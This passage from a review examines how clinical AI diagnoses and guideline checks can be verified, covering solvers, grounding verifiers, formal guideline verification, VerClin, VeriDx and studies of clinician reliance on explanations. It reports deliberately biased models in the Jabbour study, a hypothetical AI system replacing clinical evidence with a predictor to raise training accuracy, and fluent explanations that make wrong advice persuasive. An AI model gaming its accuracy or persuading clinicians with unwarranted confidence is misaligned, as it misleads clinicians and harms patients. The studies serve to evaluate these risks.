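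One compromise is to presume that an unmentioned finding is absent only where the source is known to be complete. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests whether language models can follow such instructions. It poses the same scenario with the record described as complete, incomplete or partly complete, and counts a model as correct only if it answers every version correctly. It finds that a model can have good overall accuracy and still make substantial mistakes of this kind. A department could require every chest film report to comment explicitly on the lung bases, and treat only the other findings as absent when unmentioned.

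The clinician can also mark the shadow as true and run the check again. If embolism changes from "supported" to "unsupported", the proof depended on the film, and someone should look at the film again.

### Is diagnosis a matter of deduction?

A more basic objection is that findings rarely entail a diagnosis. In the likelihood-ratio table for the breathless patient, the four findings made embolism 86% probable. About one in seven patients with the same findings would have pneumonia, so embolism doesn't follow logically from them. A solver using only rules without exceptions would mark embolism as unsupported until a CT scan showed the clot. A solver using the film rule would prove embolism, but the diagnosis would be wrong for some of those patients.

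Deduction also differs from diagnosis in that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows after someone adds another, whereas a diagnosis that was reasonable in the morning may be unreasonable once the patient mentions a week of coughing. The closed-world assumption reduces this difference by treating unreported findings as absent, so that a newly reported finding replaces a premise instead of only adding one. This works only if a rule includes that finding.

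Defenders can reply that the solver is meant only to check whether the impression follows from the findings under the rules, which is all that Singh and colleagues claim. "Supported" then means that the agreed rules allow this diagnosis on these findings. Many radiological conclusions are also close to restatements of what is on the film. A pneumothorax, for example, is air between the lung and the chest wall, so a report that describes such air but doesn't list a pneumothorax has a clear logical fault. Even where the findings can't entail a disease, they may entail an action. A rule that certain findings call for a CT scan can hold without exception because people decided on it.

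This reply works for faults within a report. It helps much less when the disagreement is between embolism and pneumonia and the findings are compatible with both. A careful knowledge base would entail neither diagnosis, so the clinician would still have to weigh the probabilities.

*VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) replaces entailment with a list of obligations. Anyone who proposes a disease should look for certain evidence, order certain tests and rule out certain alternatives. Each lung disease has a profile of these obligations, drawn from guidelines and reviewed by physicians. A program marks each obligation as satisfied, unresolved or violated, and counts a missing observation as unresolved, not as negative. If someone proposed embolism for the breathless patient, at least two obligations would be unresolved, because nobody has done a CT scan or ruled out pneumonia. A clinician can act on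 the unresolved obligations even though they don't settle who is right, and could have the program check their own diagnosis of pneumonia the same way.

Cao and Chen tested the method on 188 complex lung cases, releasing the information in three stages. With GPT-5.5, the full method scored 0.68 for revising the diagnosis after new evidence and 0.71 for the final diagnosis. Without the disease profiles, those scores fell to 0.36 and 0.62. The method does not prove that a diagnosis follows from the findings, because language models both extract the claims and judge whether they meet the obligations. Cao and Chen acknowledge that an early misreading can carry through to the end.

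### Checking the premises

The solver treats the reported findings as true, so something else has to check them. A grounding verifier is a model that checks whether a source supports a statement. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues, 2026) describes verifiers trained to compare statements such as "pleural effusion is present" with both the radiologist's report on the patient and a passage cited from Radiopaedia, a reference site.

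Earlier tests of such verifiers removed or swapped the citation but kept the same report, so a verifier could pass them without using the report. The researchers therefore built pairs of examples with the same statement and citation but reports on different patients, with one report consistent with the statement and the other contradicting it. Only a verifier that uses the report can tell the two examples apart. A simple word-counting program that never received the report beat every general-purpose language model in the comparison on the standard measure of how well a verifier separates good examples from bad, but it did no better than chance on the pairs.

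The researchers set each verifier's threshold so that it accepted 90% of supported examples, then tested it on sentences from radiology reports, including some into which a language model had inserted errors. Verifiers trained on the new examples accepted an average of 24% of the statements that the report contradicted. Verifiers trained without contradicted examples accepted 83%. General-purpose language models with no special training accepted 23% to 38%, but their decisions depended little on the citation. They accepted 83% of statements that agreed with the report but weren't supported by the citation, compared with 17% for the specially trained verifiers.

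Statements written by actual report generators were harder to check. The specially trained verifiers accepted 27% to 58% of the generated statements that the radiologist's report contradicted. Each statement was also only about whether one of seven findings was present or absent, so claims about severity, location or change over time remain untested.

Part of the error rate comes from the closed-world assumption, under which the researchers treat unmentioned findings as absent. The specially trained verifiers accepted only 2% to 11% of statements that called a finding absent when the report's impression affirmed it, but 24% to 73% of statements that called a finding present when the impression didn't mention it. Statements of the second kind count as contradictions only because of this assumption. If the finding was visible, the verifier was right to accept the statement.

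These verifiers rely on a report that a radiologist has already written and don't examine the image, so they can't settle a dispute about whether the report is complete. *VeriFact* (2025) has the same limitation with patient records. It uses a language model to judge whether a patient's record supports the statements in computer-written clinical text. If no one recorded the breathless patient's week of coughing, this kind of check would find no support for a true statement about it.

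### Checking the steps of a written argument

A statement can match its source and still be a poor reason for the conclusion. *EVIGEN* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system that predicts an outcome, such as death within a year, from a patient's record and explains the prediction in steps. A first component selects the passages in the record that contribute most to the prediction. A language model then writes five reasons, each with a word-for-word quotation and a short argument. A third component, the step verifier, flags steps that look unreliable.

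A program can search for each quotation in the note it cites, so a hospital could catch many invented quotations cheaply, without a solver or a second language model. All five quotations were present, allowing for small differences, in 49% to 86% of explanations, depending on the language model and the outcome. When the same models received the whole record instead of selected passages, the figure was between 1% and 43%.

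The arguments are harder to check. Li and colleagues trained the step verifier on explanations in which GPT-4o-mini had corrupted some steps, for example by altering a number or adding an invented claim. Given one sound step and one corrupted in this way, the verifier would score the sound one higher about 98% of the time.

The verifier did much worse on errors that arose naturally. Li and colleagues had a language model write ten explanations for each of 300 patients, ranked each patient's explanations by the verifier's score, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the reasoning in each was consistent. GPT-4o passed 42.3% of the lowest-ranked explanations, compared with 54.1% of the rest. It passed 56.7% of the top-ranked ones, so choosing the top-ranked explanation would improve on a random choice by less than four points, and more than four in ten of those chosen would still fail. GPT-4o's judgements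 may be wrong, and no human expert labelled the steps. But the drop in performance suggests that the verifier had mainly learned to recognise the kinds of errors that GPT-4o-mini had been told to introduce.

Even a perfect step verifier would miss some problems that matter in a disagreement, such as omitted findings. It could confirm that the record mentions a swollen calf and that a swollen calf suggests a clot, even if the explanation leaves out the finding that favours pneumonia. Li and colleagues describe their verifier as a preliminary screening tool and have not yet tested whether its flags help clinicians find errors.

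## Can medical rules and guidelines be written so that a machine can check them?

A solver can only apply medical rules that someone has written in logic. Most of medicine's agreed rules are in clinical guidelines, where medical societies recommend, in prose written for doctors, how to diagnose or treat a disease. Researchers have tried since the 1970s to turn medical knowledge into explicit rules, and soon found that a program could follow a rule correctly without being able to justify it.

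### Replaying the rules

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, used several hundred if-then rules to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. To test a possible conclusion, it looked for a rule that would establish that conclusion, then checked each of the rule's conditions by applying other rules or asking the doctor.

When MYCIN prompted the doctor for data, the doctor could type "why" to see the rule the program was trying to apply. Typing "why" again displayed the rule that needed the first rule's conclusion. After MYCIN reached a conclusion, typing "how" listed the rules behind it. Suppose a similar program had the flight rule for the breathless patient (a long flight, a swollen calf and no fever mean embolism) and prompted the doctor about fever. If the doctor typed "why", the program would display that the flight and the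 swollen calf were already recorded, and that a normal temperature would meet the rule's last condition.

These answers were faithful, since the program displayed the same rules that it ran. But they wouldn't tell a clinician who expected pneumonia why a normal temperature should count towards embolism, because the program works without that reason and the rule doesn't contain it.

William Clancey, who adapted MYCIN for teaching, illustrated the problem with a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to calcium in growing teeth and stains them, but the rule includes only the age limit. A doctor treating a seven-year-old with a life-threatening infection might reasonably accept stained teeth, but would need to know the reason for the rule to make that decision.

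Swartout (1981) pointed out in *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs* that a program that translates its code into English can describe what it does but not why that is reasonable. His system, XPLAIN, wrote the advice program itself, which let it keep the reasons. He tried it on a program that adjusts doses of digitalis, a heart drug.

XPLAIN started from a broad goal, such as giving digitalis safely, and two stores of knowledge. The first held medical facts, for example that digitalis can cause dangerous heart rhythms and that high blood calcium makes these rhythms more likely. The second held general principles of treatment, such as lowering a dose when the patient has something that adds to the drug's toxic effect. XPLAIN combined the two into a step that checks the patient's calcium and lowers the dose if it is high, and recorded how it had done so.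 If a doctor asked why the program needed the calcium level, XPLAIN could use this record to give the medical reason.

The method works only for programs built this way, and a neural network has no such record. The reasons are only as good as the stored facts, but a doctor who disagrees can see which fact to dispute.

### Errors in published guidelines

A European project called Protocure tested whether guidelines themselves were sound. In *Improving medical protocols by formal methods*, ten Teije, Marcos and colleagues (2006) chose two well-regarded ones, an American guideline on jaundice in healthy newborns and a Dutch one for general practitioners on type 2 diabetes.

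The researchers first translated each guideline into Asbru, a language for medical plans. An Asbru plan lists its intentions, the conditions for starting, abandoning and completing it, and its steps, which may be smaller plans with their own time limits. The ten-page jaundice guideline became about 40 plans. They then translated the plans into the logic of KIV, a program that helps people construct mathematical proofs and checks every step.

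They found most of the faults during the first translation, before they had tried to prove anything:

| Fault | Jaundice | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 1 | 4 |
| Incomplete | 10 | 38 |
| Inconsistent | 6 | 0 |
| Redundant | 0 | 2 |

For example, the jaundice guideline lists a "rapid" rise in bilirubin, the yellow pigment that causes jaundice, as a warning sign, but doesn't define "rapid". It covers only healthy newborns and excludes babies who become jaundiced in their first 24 hours, yet it also recommends a blood test for those babies. A doctor might resolve such points without noticing them, but a programmer has to choose a number or a rule.

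Three medical experts considered most of the faults in the jaundice guideline minor. They rated about half of the faults in the diabetes guideline very serious, and one extremely serious.

### What the proofs established

The researchers then tried to prove that the jaundice guideline met its own aims. One aim was that intensive phototherapy, a treatment with bright light, should lower bilirubin by at least 1 mg per decilitre within four to six hours. KIV proved automatically, in more than a thousand steps, that the guideline met this aim. It does so because the plan requires the doctor to abandon the treatment if bilirubin doesn't fall enough. The proof therefore shows that no baby stays on a failing treatment under this plan, but it has little to do with whether the light works.

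Another property came from a different organisation's quality standard, which allows at most one bilirubin test after phototherapy ends. This time the proof failed, and the attempt led to a counterexample. The guideline can call for two tests if a baby remains under observation for more than 24 hours after phototherapy. The researchers could prove the property after assuming that bilirubin is normal when phototherapy stops, that observation lasts less than 24 hours, and that bilirubin is still normal afterwards. Medical experts agreed that these assumptions hold for most newborns.

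The whole exercise took more than a person-year. In *Verification of Medical Guidelines by Model Checking*, Bäumler, Balser and colleagues (2006) automated more of it with a model checker, which searches every state a system can reach for one that violates a stated property. They simplified the jaundice plans by letting each condition that involved time, such as "bilirubin has fallen within six hours", be true or false at random. The simplified version allows every course of treatment that the original allows, plus some impossible ones. Any property that holds in all of them therefore holds in the original, but someone has to examine each counterexample because it may be a false alarm.

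The program checked about 400 properties in three and a half hours. Most were structural, for example that every plan eventually ends. It also found a case in which the plan continues even though bilirubin doesn't fall during intensive phototherapy. This contradicts the property that KIV had proved, presumably because the two studies used different versions of the plan.

The printed plan suggests how this can happen. A baby can start intensive phototherapy either because bilirubin is very high or because ordinary phototherapy has failed, but the rule for stopping treatment that isn't working applies only when bilirubin is very high. A baby with a lower level could therefore stay under the lights without improving. Bäumler and colleagues attribute such errors to people overlooking special cases when they wrote the Asbru model. A proof applies only to someone's translation of the guideline,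 so a person still has to compare that translation with the original text.

### When two guidelines conflict

Protocure examined one guideline at a time, but several guidelines can apply to a patient with several diseases. Suppose the breathless patient has an embolism and a bleeding stomach ulcer. One guideline recommends blood thinners for the embolism, while the other forbids them because of the ulcer. Each guideline is consistent by itself, but a solver given both rules and both diagnoses will find that they can't all be true at once.

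With hundreds of rules, the clinician also needs to know which ones clash. The program can find them much as it finds an abductive explanation, by removing statements one at a time and putting one back only if its removal ends the contradiction. Here it would be left with the two diagnoses and the two rules about blood thinners.

Many conflicts between guidelines are indirect. Two guidelines may recommend different drugs that are dangerous together, and the solver can detect this only if the knowledge base includes the interaction. The knowledge base also has to include the fact that heparin is a blood thinner, and whether one treatment could safely wait until the other has finished. Even if the solver finds no conflict, there may still be one that nobody has encoded.

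The same technique can test whether guidelines meet general standards of good care. *Checking the quality of clinical guidelines using automated reasoning* (2008) gives the example of a standard that guidelines should rule out redundant prescriptions. Checking two guidelines together against this standard would show if they prescribe two drugs that do the same job.

After the solver detects a conflict, the clinician still has to decide whether the clot or the bleeding is more dangerous. If another rule offers an alternative, such as a filter in the large vein that carries blood from the legs, the solver can check whether the revised plan contains a contradiction.

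### VerClin and evidence for and against

Language models have made formal rules much easier to draft. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* describes VerClin, a system that uses a language model to turn each guideline into triggers, exclusions and a priority from low to critical. Triggers are strong, moderate or weak conditions that make the guideline relevant, and exclusions are conditions that rule it out. A language model also converts the patient's story into separate claims, each with its supporting text.

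A program then gives each condition one of VerClin's four values: entailed, contradicted, both (the record contains evidence for and against it) or unknown. "Not" swaps entailed and contradicted and leaves the other two values alone. For "and" and "or", the program applies the first line that fits:

| Order | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contradicted, if either part is contradicted | Entailed, if either part is entailed |
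| 2 | "Both", if either part has the value "both" | "Both", if either part has the value "both" |
| 3 | Entailed, if A and B are each entailed | Contradicted, if A and B are each contradicted |
| 4 | Otherwise unknown | Otherwise unknown |

Suppose the system reads the breathless patient's film as clear, but the clinician records a shadow. "The film is clear" then has the value "both". The film rule requires a clear film and a swollen calf, so its condition is also "both". The flight rule doesn't use the film, and its condition is entailed. If either rule is enough to trigger the embolism guideline, the trigger is entailed despite the dispute.

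If nobody has taken the patient's temperature, the flight rule becomes unknown and the trigger becomes "both", so the trigger no longer counts as proved. VerClin is more cautious here than the best-known four-valued logic, which the philosopher Nuel Belnap proposed in the 1970s. In Belnap's logic, "both or unknown" is true, so the disputed film would be enough to trigger the guideline.

An entailed exclusion overrides a trigger. If the exclusion is "both", the guideline stays unresolved. If it is unknown, the trigger stands, so VerClin recommends a treatment even when nobody has recorded whether the patient has the condition that rules it out.

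When an unknown could change the result, VerClin uses a language model to judge it and cite evidence from the record. Other language models, acting as specialists, then decide whether each matched guideline suits the patient. VerClin keeps a guideline if at least one of these specialist models accepts it, and a final model, GPT-5.2, writes the answer.

The paper illustrates this with an invented patient, a 52-year-old man with four days of chest tightness on exertion. He is slightly breathless, his left calf is sore, and he has recently taken a 13-hour flight. His heart tracing shows only non-specific changes, and a first test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, is normal. He asks whether he can go home. The paper contrasts two imagined answers. One, based on the most likely outcome, might stress the normal test and allow discharge. The other, from VerClin, would match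 his case to guidance on both heart disease and blood clots, and advise against discharge until doctors had checked for both. The flight and sore calf are still evidence of a possible clot, even though the troponin result is normal.

VerClin's priority levels are meant to bring dangerous possibilities to the top even when the evidence is weak. VerClin scores each guideline by adding 0 to 3 points for priority (critical to low) and 0 to 2 for the trigger (strong to weak), and presents those with the fewest points first. A critical guideline with a weak trigger gets 2 points, so it comes before a low-priority one with a strong trigger, which gets 3. But it comes after a high-priority one with a strong trigger, which gets 1. This doesn't match the paper's description, in which higher priority comes first whatever the strength of the trigger.

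### How much the formal rules added

The paper compares VerClin with GPT-5.2 alone and with GPT-5.2 plus text retrieval, which supplies the five most relevant passages from the same guideline collection. HealthBench Hard and HealthBench Professional grade answers to health questions against lists of criteria. The LLMEval-Med figure is the percentage of usable answers to 211 questions about medical reasoning, safety and ethics.

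| System | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional | LLMEval-Med subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 40.35 | 46.92 | 85.31 |
| Text retrieval | 45.71 | 69.89 | 90.52 |
| VerClin | 50.44 | 74.38 | 90.52 |

On HealthBench Professional, most of the improvement over GPT-5.2 alone came from adding the guideline text, before any formal matching. Retrieval and VerClin tied on LLMEval-Med because retrieval gave two more usable answers on reasoning and VerClin gave two more on safety and ethics.

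The guidelines came from the benchmarks' own material, including grading criteria. The researchers excluded test data from the HealthBench material, but in analyzing the specialist models they distinguish guidance written for the case at hand from guidance written for other cases. This suggests that the collection sometimes contained advice written for the question being tested. Text retrieval had the same advantage, so comparing it with VerClin is fairer than comparing either system with GPT-5.2 alone.

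The researchers also corrected VerClin's rules by studying its failures on the benchmarks later used to score it. Without these corrections, its score on HealthBench Professional fell to 69.45, slightly below text retrieval. It fell further, to 65.56, without the language model's judgements about unknowns. Removing the part that handles common clinical terms as typed logical statements raised the score by about half a point. VerClin's lead therefore depended on fitting it to the benchmarks and on a language model's judgement, as well as on logic.

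GPT-5.2 receives the accepted guidelines with an instruction to include them in its final answer, but nothing checks that answer, so the model could leave a guideline out or add something unsupported. No solver tests whether the accepted guidelines conflict either, so for the patient with an embolism and a bleeding ulcer, GPT-5.2 would have to detect the conflict itself.

### Obligations before a diagnosis

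A guideline match shows that some advice is relevant, but not whether the diagnostic work is finished. VeriDx, Cao and Chen's system, addresses this more directly by giving each suspected disease a list of obligations. Its profile for a disease covers the typical picture, findings for and against, similar diseases, missing information, essential tests, and the conditions for settling on the diagnosis. A language model extracted the profiles from 2,563 guidelines and reference documents.

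When an obligation is unmet, VeriDx may add a disease that the model overlooked to the list of suspected diseases, or add a test that the profile requires to the planned tests. It may delete a disease only if the record contains explicit evidence against it. These rules protect against dismissing a diagnosis too early, though they probably also lead to more tests.

In the experiment, the model received only the results of tests it had ordered, so its choice of tests mattered. With GPT-5.5, checking only the list of diseases raised the score for revising the diagnosis from 0.30 to 0.66, and checking only the tests raised the score for planning them from 0.24 to 0.64. Using both checks raised the score for the final diagnosis from 0.60 to 0.71. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 showed similar gains.

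The medical content of the profiles seems to matter more than checking itself. Without the profiles, most of GPT-5.5's gain in the final diagnosis disappeared, and its treatment plans scored 0.48, below the 0.61 they scored with no verification. Profiles that specialists wrote by hand scored only slightly higher than the extracted ones. A language model graded all of these results, so the scores measure agreement with that model's reading of the specialists' answers. The method hasn't yet been tested with a clinician who disagrees.

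### Checking the kind of evidence

A rule can also be wrong because it relies on the wrong kind of evidence. A system might learn to predict pneumonia from the words "probable pneumonia" in a referral letter, but those words are another doctor's opinion, not a finding in the patient.

In *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages*, Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues (2026) propose checking which kinds of evidence a rule uses before it goes into use. Their example is a program that searches a patient's DNA for variants that might cause disease. Every variable has labels for its purpose, its field of knowledge, the biological scale it describes and the method that produced it. Whoever writes a rule declares which kinds of evidence it uses, and a validator compares those declarations with the labels. The researchers call the declarations meta-predicates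 because they are statements about the conditions (predicates) in a rule.

In one example, a rule selects genetic variants that doctors have reported in patients, and is labeled as using clinical evidence. Suppose an AI system replaces this test with a computer prediction of whether a variant is harmful, because that improves accuracy on the training data. The validator rejects the new rule because a prediction isn't clinical evidence.

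The check is weak because each declaration needs only one matching variable. A rule that declares "patient finding" and tests for a swollen calf would pass, even if someone added the referral letter's opinion as another condition. The researchers chose this lenient test because many existing rules mix types of evidence. They also propose declarations that forbid particular evidence, such as a patient's postcode, but have not implemented them.

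People also have to assign the labels, and they can do so inconsistently. The paper gives a variant's population frequency one method label in its worked trace and another in its table of examples, although each variable should have only one. Bouzinier and colleagues acknowledge that a rule can use the right kind of evidence and still be clinically wrong, for instance because of a badly chosen threshold. They have not yet tested whether the method reduces errors.

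### What conformity to a guideline proves

Suppose a checker confirms that the embolism guideline calls for a CT scan in a breathless patient, but the clinician wants to treat the patient for pneumonia without one. The check shows that the recommendation follows from the recorded findings and the encoded guideline. How much weight the check should carry depends on why the clinician disagrees.

The clinician may know something that isn't in the record. If they enter it and run the check again, the new fact could satisfy one of the guideline's exclusions, in which case the guideline itself supports the clinician. If the result doesn't change, the fact may be irrelevant, or the people who wrote the guideline may not have foreseen it.

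The patient may also be unusual. A baby who stays under observation for more than 24 hours may need a second bilirubin test, which breaks the quality standard even though no one has made a mistake. The three assumptions behind that proof are more useful to a clinician than the verdict because they show which facts to check about this baby, but a system that reports only "conforms" or "violates" leaves them out.

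Exceptions are hard to encode because experts often haven't agreed on them. Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2026), in *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, trained a small language model to calculate published scores for intensive-care patients step by step, and used a program to check each step against the official rule. The model applied the rules almost perfectly. A model nearly nine times larger, which was given the rules and one worked example but wasn't trained on them, derived the correct total for one score, SAPS-II, in only 32% of cases.

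But there is no consensus on which existing illnesses should change such scores, or by how much, so the researchers simulated doctors' corrections using exceptions from the literature. They left out guidelines that depend on clinical judgement, imaging or descriptions of symptoms, all of which are needed to diagnose the breathless patient.

The clinician may instead think the guideline is wrong or out of date. According to ten Teije and colleagues, most guidelines are revised only every five years, so a checker could mark a better new treatment as a violation. Checking against the old guideline cannot settle that dispute, because the dispute is about the medical evidence.

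A violation is still a reason to look again, though sometimes a weak one. In the NHS prescribing study, the clinician saw no need to act on many of the flagged problems.

Conforming to a guideline is even weaker evidence for a diagnosis. The clinician's antibiotics may conform to the pneumonia guideline and the scan to the embolism guideline, but that doesn't show which disease the patient has. Guidelines for dangerous diseases also tend to apply on little evidence, as with the man with chest tightness, who might have had neither a heart attack nor a clot. The embolism guideline can therefore justify the scan even when embolism isn't the more likely diagnosis, and a clinician who still expects pneumonia can follow it and order the scan.

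## Do explanations help clinicians tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one?

A CT scan should soon make the breathless patient's diagnosis clear. In many disagreements, no such test exists or the test is risky, so the clinician has to decide from the system's output whether to believe it. An explanation helps with that decision if, compared with the prediction alone, it makes clinicians more accurate when the system is right and no less accurate when the system is wrong.

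Average accuracy can hide a failure. Suppose a system is right in a fraction *a* of cases, and adding an explanation raises clinicians' accuracy by *g* points in those cases but lowers it by *l* points in the others. Then:

average change = *a* × *g* − (1 − *a*) × *l*

Suppose a system is right in 85% of cases, and an explanation raises clinicians' accuracy by 5 percentage points when the system is right but lowers it by 10 when the system is wrong. Their average accuracy still rises by 2.75 points (0.85 × 5 − 0.15 × 10), although they catch fewer of the system's errors. Any display that made clinicians follow a fairly accurate system more often could have this effect, even if it contained no information about the patient. An experiment therefore has to report clinicians' accuracy separately for cases the system gets right and cases it gets wrong.

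### Checking the answer

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. For example, if a program claims that 8,633 is not a prime number and gives the factors 89 and 97, anyone can multiply them to confirm the claim without knowing how the program found them. A chart of the digits that most influenced the program would not let the user verify the claim, even if the chart were accurate.

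Some diagnoses can be checked this way. A system that finds an embolism on a CT scan can mark the artery, and a radiologist can look there for the clot. But if the system infers an embolism from a clear chest film and a swollen calf, it has no clot to mark. The clinician can examine the calf, but swelling there doesn't confirm a clot in the lungs. Fok and Weld think most tasks are like the second case, which would explain why people given a system's explanations so rarely do better than both the system alone and people working without it.

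For explanations to help, checking the AI's answer also has to be easier than solving the problem from scratch. *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* describes an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they were simpler than the task, but not when they were equally complex. Paying people for correct decisions also reduced over-reliance.

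The argument may be slightly too strong. If a system's explanations tended to be worse when its answers were wrong, a clinician could treat a poor explanation as a warning without verifying anything. The explanation's quality would have a likelihood ratio, like any other finding. Experiments are needed to find out whether explanations from real systems have this property.

### Heat maps that showed a biased model

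In the best-known early experiment, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with respiratory failure. These patients were much like the breathless one. A classifier rated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-ray areas that influenced its ratings.

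According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, clinicians were about 73% accurate without help. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The researchers also trained models to be biased. One rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heat maps did not help them recover the lost accuracy.

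This result weakens the hope that clinicians will spot bad reasoning if they can see it. The highlighted bones had nothing to do with pneumonia, and the clinicians knew what pneumonia looks like. But they first had to understand that the colours marked what had influenced the model, which Jabbour identified as part of the difficulty. Even a clinician who understood the map would have learned only that the model's reason was bad, not whether the patient had pneumonia. At best, the map could have led clinicians to ignore the model and return to their own 73% accuracy, but it mostly failed to do so.

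### Written explanations of skin diagnoses

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four displays. The first gave only a classifier's prediction and its confidence. The others added a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a vision-language model. GPT-4V only justified the classifier's diagnosis and did not make its own. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. DHInsights' report on the published version, *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), gives the same main figures as the preprint.

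In the first experiment, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 moles were melanomas or harmless. The system was right about ten and wrong about two. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy with each display.

| Display | System right | System wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
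| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped most when the system was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation made right advice about 56% more helpful and wrong advice about 45% more harmful, as one would expect if the explanation simply made people more willing to follow the system. After adjustment for participants' characteristics, the extra loss from wrong advice was 4.8 points, but its size is uncertain (95% interval 0.3 to 9.3).

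The written explanation still had the best average because the system was right on five out of six images. By the formula above, the explanation would lose its advantage over the prediction alone if the system were right less than about 58% of the time.

A reader can check an explanation and still be misled. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other. A lay reader can see the asymmetry in the photograph but can't tell whether that much of it means cancer. Xu and colleagues found that the written explanations rarely contained invented signs but often cited ambiguous ones. When the system was right, lay people did better with written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor than with poor heat maps (by 11.7 points) or poor sets of similar images (by 9.2). Zewe reports in *The benefits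 of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

### Did expertise protect the physicians?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing their top three diagnoses for each of 12 images. Most images showed one of four conditions, such as Lyme disease, that doctors have been found to diagnose less well on dark skin. Without the system, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The bare prediction raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation by 17.7. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points in favour of the bare prediction to 4.4 points in favour of the explanation, so the study doesn't establish that either was better.

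Wrong predictions changed the physicians' accuracy by about 2 percentage points at most, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected them. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time before seeing a prediction, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. About 38 physicians saw each display, and each received two or three wrong predictions, for roughly 95 answers per display. If the physicians did as well on these images as on the others, only about 11 of those 95 answers would have been right before the system gave its prediction. Switching from one wrong diagnosis to the system's wrong diagnosis would not have changed a physician's accuracy.

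The study's measure of deference has a similar problem. It classes participants as deferential if all their correct answers were on images that the system also got right. A physician who ignored the system and was right 11.5% of the time would still have about a 70% to 80% chance of missing every image that the system missed, and so of being classed as deferential.

Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students, who relied on the system more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students (95% interval 0.4 to 13.0). This supports the idea that expertise protects against over-reliance, though people who know less would score higher on this measure even if they ignored the system.

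Written explanations had one benefit for the physicians, whose confidence was more closely correlated with their accuracy (0.49, compared with 0.08 when they had no help). Clinicians who can tell when they are guessing may be more likely to order a test or ask a colleague, but the experiment did not include those options.

Half of the participants in each experiment gave their own diagnosis before seeing the system's diagnosis, and the other half saw it first. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders. When the system's diagnosis came first with a written explanation, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents this as a weak point in physicians' resistance to bad advice. However, each combination of display and order had only about 19 physicians, so the difference is about four people.

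### Equally fluent when wrong

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, gave 257 medical students in China a moderately difficult task. The students chose a drug from five options for each of 15 written cases, making 3,855 decisions in total. The paper calls these diagnostic decisions, but they were choices of treatment. The students had scored 61.7% on similar questions beforehand, while GPT-4o, which advised them, was right in 73.4% of cases.

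Each student first divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs, then saw GPT-4o's advice and divided the points again. Half of the students also saw its reasons. The payment rules gave students an incentive to report their real beliefs.

Compared with the same advice without explanations, explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 points when GPT-4o was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The average gain was 3.3 points, but it would disappear if GPT-4o were right less than about 44% of the time.

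Khanna and colleagues think this happened because a language model generates its explanation from the case and its own answer, without any information about whether that answer is correct. If right and wrong answers are equally likely to come with fluent explanations, fluency has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the reader should ignore it. In their mathematical model, they assume that readers instead give the answer extra weight, which grows exponentially with the quality of the explanation.

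The researchers estimated how reliable the students thought GPT-4o was from how far their beliefs moved. With explanations, the students treated it as 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong, while its true accuracy was about 73%. Explanations caused only part of this overestimate, since they raised the implied accuracy by 4.3 points over advice alone. The students also trusted wrong advice a little less than right advice, so the claim in the paper's abstract that physicians can't distinguish helpful from misleading guidance is too strong.

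One of the paper's examples is a 68-year-old man who has had a heart attack and has high levels of two blood fats, LDL cholesterol and triglycerides. GPT-4o gave a 70% probability to atorvastatin, which mainly lowers cholesterol, and 30% to fenofibrate, which mainly lowers triglycerides. Its explanation includes the patient's test results, which a student could check against the case. But the choice of drug depends on which fat to treat first. The explanation gives a rule for this, that statins such as atorvastatin should have priority, but a student who didn't already know the rule had no way to verify it.

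Some students saw percentages like these, and others saw a single recommendation. Explanations of wrong advice led to a loss of 6.6 points among students who saw percentages and 3.1 points among those who saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues suggest that the percentages create doubt and the explanation then removes it.

Explanations of wrong advice did the most harm to students who scored well on the initial test but were unsure of their answers. These students lost 12.4 points when GPT-4o was wrong and gained only 3.6 when it was right, an average loss of about 0.7 points. A student who is usually right but unsure has correct answers to lose and is open to persuasion. Students who scored poorly but were confident gained 9.9 points from explanations.

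### Three formats for radiologists

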